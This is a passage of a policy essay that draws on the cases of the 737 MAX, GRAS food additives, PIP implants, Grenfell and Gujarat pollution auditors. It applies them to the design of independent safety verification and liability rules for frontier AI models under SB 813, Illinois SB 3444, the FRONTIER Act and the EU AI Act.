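The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In its final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Trump administration had found the delegation system effective and recommended that the FAA keep it.

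Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a maker of large airliners selects for delegated work, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. These changes addressed a known problem, since 39 per cent of the delegated employees who replied to a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions that depend on them.

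These changes would have made the MCAS error easier to catch, but they have not solved every problem at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factory and limited production. After the crashes, it had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificates for individual MAX planes. It returned part of that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore adjust a company's authority as its record changes.

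### Food companies that approve their own ingredients

Since 1958, new food additives have needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law exempts ingredients that qualified experts generally recognise as safe, such as vinegar. "Safe" means that competent scientists are reasonably certain the ingredient will cause no harm in its intended use. Companies can also use the exemption for new ingredients without notifying the FDA, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) explains.

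If a company does notify the FDA, the agency reviews the company's reasoning and usually replies that it has "no questions". Companies have withdrawn about 15 per cent of their notices. Withdrawing a notice ends the review but does not in itself stop the company from selling the ingredient.

Neltner, Alger and Maffini (2013) studied the 451 safety decisions that companies reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, and an employee of a consulting firm selected by the manufacturer made another 13 per cent, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Expert panels made the other 290, but no independent third party chose the experts for any panel. One person sat on 128 of the panels, and at least one of the ten busiest experts sat on 225, or 78 per cent.

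The study shows that conflicts of interest were common, but not that the ingredients were dangerous. The busiest expert was a professor of toxicology who had edited a leading journal, and NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a defender who argued that critics should be pleased to have someone so experienced. The Center for Public Integrity found that at least four of the ten busiest experts had also been consultants for cigarette makers. Neither fact shows whether the experts' judgments about food were right. But if the same few people sit on most panels, they will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a company can learn in advance which experts are likely to approve its product.

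The study also could not include decisions that companies never reported to the FDA. In 2022, hundreds of people fell ill after eating a lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, and more than 100 went to hospital. The company suspected tara flour, an ingredient that the FDA had never reviewed. Two years later, the FDA concluded that tara flour did not qualify for the exemption because there was too little evidence of its safety, though the agency had not proved that the flour caused the illnesses.

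Reform has been slow. In 2017, the FDA drafted guidance on choosing expert panels that was meant to reduce bias and conflicts of interest (Center for Science in the Public Interest, 2018), but such guidance does not bind companies. A federal court upheld the voluntary system in 2021. In March 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ways to stop companies from approving ingredients without notifying it, and the agency put a rule on mandatory notices on its agenda that year. Under such a rule, the FDA would know which ingredients companies are using, but companies would still make the initial decision unless the FDA also had to approve them.

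### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, mostly private organisations called notified bodies assess most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National authorities designate these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, which approved PIP's quality system and the design of its silicone breast implants.

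PIP then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. TÜV inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but always announced their visits, so staff could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV did not test finished implants or examine the company's purchase records. If, hypothetically, PIP had bought enough medical gel for 20,000 implants but sold 100,000, an inspector who compared the two numbers could have discovered the fraud without opening an implant.

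French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, up to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British government review found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic or caused cancer. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

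TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it and that the rules did not require it to test implants. Courts have disagreed over whether TÜV owed the victims anything. Even if TÜV followed every rule, the system relied on documents from a company that was lying, just as the second doctors had relied on Harold Shipman's account of his patients' deaths.

The EU's stricter rules, which have applied since 2021, address several of these weaknesses. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose whether another has already refused the application. This makes it harder to look for a lenient one, although the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

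Authorities also became stricter about which organisations could be notified bodies. Fewer qualified at first, and the EU postponed deadlines for existing devices because the remaining bodies could not review them all in time.

Comparing the EU with the United States, where the FDA itself decides whether to approve high-risk devices, gives some evidence on private approval. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Of those approved first in the EU, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. The difference may not be due to private inspectors, because US law also demanded stronger evidence that devices worked. European patients got many useful devices sooner.

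### Grenfell Tower and the private building inspectors

English building regulations required a building's outside walls to "adequately resist" the spread of fire, given its height, use and position. Government guidance suggested ways to meet this duty, but was unclear enough that many builders thought it allowed combustible cladding on tall buildings. On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread up such cladding and killed 72 people.

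From 1985, a developer could have either the local council or a private "approved inspector" check its building. At Grenfell, the council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, did the checking and certified in 2016 that the refurbishment complied. Its inspector was handling more than 100 projects at once. The UK government's *Problem statement for the building control independent panel* describes individual failings and a wider lack of capacity at the council, and a collective failure to challenge the use of combustible products. The disaster shows how an open standard can be applied when the inspector has little time and relies on what the builders submit. Because the council did the checking, the disaster does not show that public inspectors would have been safer than private ones.

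The Grenfell Tower inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that approved inspectors had a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers that conflicted with their duty to the public. The National House Building Council, a large private inspector, had learned that builders were widely using combustible insulation on tall buildings, but was unwilling to upset its customers and the industry by revealing the extent of the practice. The inquiry also found that the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier of building products, had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously. The board had issued a misleading certificate for the type of cladding panel used at Grenfell. Designers and inspectors relied on such certificates, so an error in one could affect many buildings.

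The inquiry asked the government to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work. In March 2025, the government set up the Building Control Independent Panel to answer that question. The panel concluded that it would not design a system in which developers "choose their own regulator". According to Fire Safety Matters' *Panel reports on broken Building Control system*, the panel wants to end that choice in the long term but would let developers state a preference for now, with private companies still doing some of the work. According to the UK government's *Building control independent panel report government response*, ministers accept the panel's overall diagnosis but want to make changes gradually.

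In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of most new tall residential buildings in England, so inspectors no longer had to decide whether such materials met the requirement that walls "adequately" resist the spread of fire. Since 2023, a public Building Safety Regulator, rather than an inspector chosen by the developer, has checked all residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. But the regulator struggled to keep up, and in 2025 many applications that it aimed to decide within 12 weeks took more than twice as long.

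### A randomized experiment with pollution auditors

These cases cannot show what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the inspectors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested such a change with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent the results to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report, but everyone the researchers interviewed considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples cost roughly 40,000 rupees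 at a typical textile factory. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 factories near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) per factory.
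- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose results were close to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

If each factory has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit and an auditor falsifies results at ten factories, engineers have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of rechecking at least one of them. A difference between the auditor's and engineers' results at one factory does not prove cheating, because pollution varies from day to day. Chance is a much less likely explanation if the auditor's results are consistently lower.

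Near the end of the experiment, engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the two groups. Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported readings just below the limit, where a false result would attract little attention, at 73 per cent of factories, while the engineers found such readings at 19 per cent.

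Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of measurements as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The drop was not due to better auditors joining the scheme, since auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations under the new ones.

Pollution also fell at the factories under the new rules. Six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old rules. For organic pollution in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the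 most extreme measurements, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of measurements actually within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution most but often remained above the limit, while those slightly above it did little. This is because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where factories expected a serious penalty.

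The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so there was no randomized comparison. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors would eventually bribe the engineers. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but warned that these figures rested on strong assumptions.

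Gujarat's scheme was also unusually corrupt, and auditors sometimes charged less than an honest audit would cost. A careful AI evaluator would probably have less room to improve. But it would have the same weak incentive to report accurately if the company under review could replace it for reporting bad results.

### The case for delegation

No regulator could easily do all this work itself. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The FAA and its predecessors had used private engineers and inspectors for decades, and flying became far safer over that time. For almost 16 years after February 2009, no accident on a US airliner killed more than one passenger. Pilots, air traffic controllers and better equipment deserve much of the credit, but flying can be very safe even when regulators delegate extensively.

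Delegation also lets a regulator concentrate on new features. A manufacturer's engineer can confirm that a familiar type of seat passes a standard strength test, and an official adds little by repeating the work. The case for delegation is weaker for MCAS, which was new to the 737 and whose safety depended on an untested assumption about pilots. Frontier AI models are more like MCAS than the seat, since each may have abilities its developer has not seen before.

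The number of inspections is less of an obstacle for frontier AI because few companies train the most capable models. But a government short of specialists might still have to use private evaluators for years while it trained its own, just as England's building panel would keep using private companies.

### Which safeguards AI schemes include

The strongest evidence, from Gujarat, supports changing who chooses and pays the inspector, combined with rechecks. The other cases are less conclusive but suggest further safeguards. The PIP case shows why inspectors should make surprise visits and test the product itself. The 737 MAX case shows why a manufacturer should have to disclose unfavourable tests and later changes. At Grenfell, even a public inspector needed a clearer standard and more time.

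The table applies these lessons to three AI schemes.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone else chooses the assessor** | No | No, but the Commission can do its own evaluation | No |
| **Someone else pays the assessor** | No | No, except for the Commission's own work | No |
| **A public body can recheck the result** | Yes, by ordering another assessment | Yes | No |
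| **The standard is measurable** | No, benefits must "outweigh" risk | Partly, through tiers that the developer writes | No |
| **Officials can act on a bad result** | Only if a catastrophe is imminent | Yes, with fines and restrictions | No |

The FRONTIER Act also has conflict-of-interest rules and would send verifiers' reports directly to the government, so a developer could not withhold them as Boeing withheld its simulator result. California's SB 53 requires no outside assessment.

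None of these schemes requires random rechecks. Gujarat's 20 per cent recheck rate would be too low for AI because there are so few assessments. A verifier that files two reports a year would have only a 36 per cent chance of being rechecked that year. With perhaps ten reports a year from the whole industry, an agency could recheck all of them at first, then recheck fewer from verifiers whose results were confirmed.

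The agency would also need measurements it could repeat and compare. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and see whether the numbers matched. A second team could likewise repeat a biology test on the same version of a model, but it could not recheck a verifier's opinion that the model's benefits outweigh its risks unless the law had first specified how to measure both.

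## What legal protection does a certificate give the company that holds it?

A certificate protects a company in court only as far as a statute or a judge allows. Under California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, an AI company sued for harm can cite an outside audit but can still lose the case. Earlier drafts of SB 813 and a bill in Illinois would have given developers much more protection.

Without such a statute, victims in the United States usually sue for negligence. California holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. The victim has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. A certificate can affect the claim in five ways:

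- immunity, which blocks the claim even if the company was careless
- a safe harbour, which blocks the claim if the company meets stated conditions, such as publishing a report
- a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the company took care until the victim produces evidence that it did not
- evidence of care, which a judge or jury can give as much or as little weight as they like
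- no effect at all.

American courts normally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, but not as proof of it, because a reasonable company might have done more. A driver who keeps to a 70-mile-per-hour limit in thick fog can still be negligent. Congress can change this rule for particular products. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical device before giving it full premarket approval. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients cannot bring most state-law claims over the safety of a device approved this way.

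### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered close to full immunity. If a private certifier's approval of a model or application was in force when someone was hurt, the defendant had a complete defence unless its misconduct was intentional. The defence also covered businesses that used the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because anything they found could help prove intent.

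Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Businesses that used the system lost their protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, which includes this presumption. A victim could overcome it fairly easily, with any admissible evidence that the court found to be "contrary to the presumption". An expert's testimony that the developer had skipped a standard test might have been enough, but the victim would still have had to prove negligence in the usual way.

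By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), although a cost estimate in the same document still mentioned it. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption did not return.

Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only a piece of evidence. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause applies whatever the audit found, so an audit that criticised the developer's safeguards could help the victims by showing that the developer knew about the weakness.

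The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to this clause in an August letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The group pointed out that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether one applies. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits in case someone sued them, and it asked legislators to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence. The law only partly meets that request. It does not create liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, but victims could still cite a missing audit alongside other evidence.

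The clause will matter little at first. The law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

Illinois considered a safe harbour that required no outside judgment of safety. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

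The protocol had to summarise the developer's thresholds and the actions it "may take" when a model reached them. The bill did not require the thresholds to be adequate. The developer also had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so on a literal reading it could have stopped following the protocol afterwards and kept its protection, as long as it was not reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. It would then have filed a certification with the state's attorney general. The certification would have confirmed only that the agreement existed, so a developer could truthfully have filed one for a model that had failed the agency's tests. A developer that agreed to be bound by the requirements in the EU's code of practice would also have qualified.

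Oddly, the shield would also have given the developer the most protection in the worst disasters. If an attack killed 60 people and did little property damage, the victims could have sued for ordinary negligence, but if it killed 160, they would have had to prove recklessness or show that the developer had failed to meet one of the shield's conditions.

OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability shield and had only been "silent" on it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, and it went no further that session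 (BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which includes yearly compliance audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### What following the EU code proves

The EU's AI Act lets developers rely on an approved code of practice to show the European Commission that they meet their duties until official European standards are ready. The Commission and the member states judged the current code adequate in August 2025. A developer that follows the code can cite it as evidence of how it manages systemic risk, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Following an official standard would protect a developer more, because EU law would then presume that it complied.

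This protects the developer from the regulator but not from victims' claims for compensation. The AI Act does not give the code any effect on those claims, which depend on national law and the EU's product liability rules. New liability rules that cover software, including AI, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect hurt them, but not that anyone was careless. Judges take safety requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective, so the code might affect the decision. SB 3444 would therefore have given developers more protection in Illinois for accepting the EU's requirements than they get in Europe.

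### Who would pay after an attack

Suppose a verifier certifies a model's biological safeguards in March. It uses the best methods available and honestly concludes that the risk is acceptable. In October, a small group uses the model to help plan an attack that kills 300 people and causes $4 billion in losses. The verifier's tests had missed a way around the safeguards. The attackers are liable but have no money to pay damages.

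The result depends on both the certificate and what the developer did. In one version, the developer was as careful as the verifier and didn't know about the weakness. In the other, its staff discovered the weakness in August and did nothing, which a court finds careless but not reckless.

| Effect of the certificate | Example | If the developer was careful | If the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
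| **Immunity** | SB 813, March 2025 | The victims bear the loss | The victims bear the loss |
| **Safe harbour** | Illinois SB 3444 | The victims bear the loss | The victims bear the loss, unless the developer missed a condition |
| **Rebuttable presumption** | SB 813, May 2025 | The victims bear the loss | The developer pays if the victims overcome the presumption and prove negligence |
| **Evidence of care** | SB 813 as signed | The victims bear the loss | The developer pays if the victims prove negligence |
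| **No effect on victims' claims** | EU code of practice | The developer may have to pay if the model was defective | The developer may have to pay if the model was defective |

If everyone took reasonable care, the American victims lose whether or not the developer has a certificate, because negligence law does not compensate people for harm caused by reasonable mistakes. Immunity and the safe harbour make the most difference when the developer was careless, because they protect it if the verifier did its work reasonably.

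European victims may be able to recover damages from a developer even if it was careful. Unless national law excludes the defence, the developer could argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A reasonable certificate would support this argument but not settle it, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether the verifier knew of it.

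In every version, the victims also have to show that the model helped cause the attack. The developer might argue that the group would have succeeded without the model, or that the criminals alone were to blame. American courts are less receptive to the second argument when the company should have guarded against that kind of crime. A developer would struggle to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable if its own framework lists such attacks as a reason for its safeguards.

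Congress has already created a certificate that limits liability after mass-casualty attacks. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can certify anti-terrorism products and services. Sellers must carry insurance, and victims cannot recover more than that insurance covers. The seller of a certified product also has a legal presumption in its favour, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

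After a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, argued that its security contractor's certification barred the victims' claims. MGM later agreed to settle for about $800 million, so no court ruled on the argument. The Act at least makes a public agency review the product and guarantees some insurance money, whereas SB 813's original clause would have relied on a private certifier and guaranteed victims nothing.

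### Why a wrong certificate is hard to challenge

An open-ended standard makes it difficult to prove that a certificate was wrong. Suppose the law required 300 failed attempts by a skilled team using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If the verifier's records showed only 40 attempts, victims could prove the certificate was false without asking what anyone believed. But if the standard was "acceptable mitigation of risk", as in the early versions of SB 813, victims could use those records to show only that some experts would have made more attempts. The verifier could call other experts who thought 40 was enough.

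A good-faith test adds another obstacle. Even if the judge considered 40 attempts far too few, the victims would have to show that the verifier did not honestly believe its conclusion. An email that reads "we both know this won't hold up" would be enough, but a sincerely overconfident verifier would leave no such email. British prosecutors had the same difficulty with doctors who certified abortions in good faith. The test protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, including those caused by incompetence.

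A reasonableness test is better for victims because it compares the verifier with competent peers, but AI verification is so new that there is little settled practice to use as a standard. In the earlier invented example, four honest verifiers gave estimates from 5 to 27 per cent. A court that heard from all four might well find any figure in that range reasonable, including the one that allowed the developer to release its model.

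Legislators could make certificates easier to challenge without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. They could require the verifier to record its tests, risk estimate and main doubts, and deny any legal benefit to a certificate that lacks this record. California's agency must at least consider poor documentation when deciding whether to suspend a verifier.

### Can victims sue the certifier?

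Certifiers have a contract with the company that pays them, but usually not with the people who get hurt. Courts have worried that a small mistake could expose an auditor to enormous claims from strangers. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that investors generally could not sue a company's auditor for ordinary negligence, but that people the auditor meant to influence could sue over careless false statements.

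Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. Victims of a biological attack could not argue that they had relied on the model's certificate, because they would never have seen it. They would have to argue that the verifier had taken on work meant to protect the public and had done it carelessly. American courts accept such claims in some circumstances, but nobody has tested one against a frontier AI verifier, and the FRONTIER Act would block most of them.

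The leading European ruling on certifiers' liability came from the PIP breast implant scandal. PIP, the manufacturer, was insolvent, so a German woman named Elisabeth Schmitt sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the private body that had approved PIP's quality system. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but that the rules of the time gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. Certifiers had to do these things only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left each country's law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

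Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice that June because there was no sign that TÜV had received such evidence. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that German law can make a certifier liable to patients for breaching its duties. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent in its work on the same implants, the opposite of the result in Schmitt's case. The EU's newer rules require surprise visits and tests of samples, so a patient could now point to a specific duty that a certifier had neglected. AI verifiers that apply a standard such as "acceptable" have few such duties.

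Even a successful claim is worth little if the certifier cannot pay. A verifier with $50 million of insurance could cover just over 1 per cent of the $4 billion in losses from the hypothetical attack. EU law requires certifiers of medical devices to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, but SB 813's criteria for verifiers do not mention insurance.

Insurance policies can also have gaps. PIP's covered only women who had their operations in France, and the EU court ruled in 2020 that the EU's ban on nationality discrimination did not forbid this limit.

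Insurers could improve safety by charging more to verifiers with weak methods, but they set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general business policies.

### Does protection make companies safer?

Supporters of legal protection argue that companies need a reason to volunteer for a demanding check. Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, proposed that companies meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for protection from some legal risk. Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that this would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". After the presumption was removed, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee.

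Opponents answer that immunity removes the reason to do more than the certifier asks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected a "check-the-box" approach and thought certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that a company could already tell a court it had met good independent standards. The group saw no reason why victims should lose their claims if the standards were poor.

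Which side is right depends on how much companies expect to pay without protection. Suppose a new filter costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $4 billion attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $20 million in expected losses a year, so a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would install it. If a certificate meant the developer would pay in only one case out of four, the filter would save it $5 million a year, and it would install the filter only if the certifier required it.

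But victims may rarely win even against an uncertified developer, because negligence and causation are so hard to prove. If they would win one case in five, the filter saves that developer only $4 million, so it has no financial reason to install it either. A certifier that required the filter would then make the public safer, even if the developer got some legal protection in return. Liability gives developers even less incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes, because no developer can pay out more than it owns.

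The case for protection therefore depends on the certifier demanding more than ordinary care, but the early version of SB 813 would not have required verifiers to apply a public definition of "acceptable" risk. A legislature that grants protection anyway can limit the harm by restricting protection to the dangers the verifier tested for, ending it when the developer learns of a new weakness, and requiring enough insurance to pay victims some compensation.

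Legislators can also avoid the bargain by making outside checks compulsory, as Illinois has done for compliance audits, so that developers need no reward for taking part. The groups that opposed SB 813's original shield, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, preferred this approach. They wanted the state to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm and to leave victims' right to sue unchanged.
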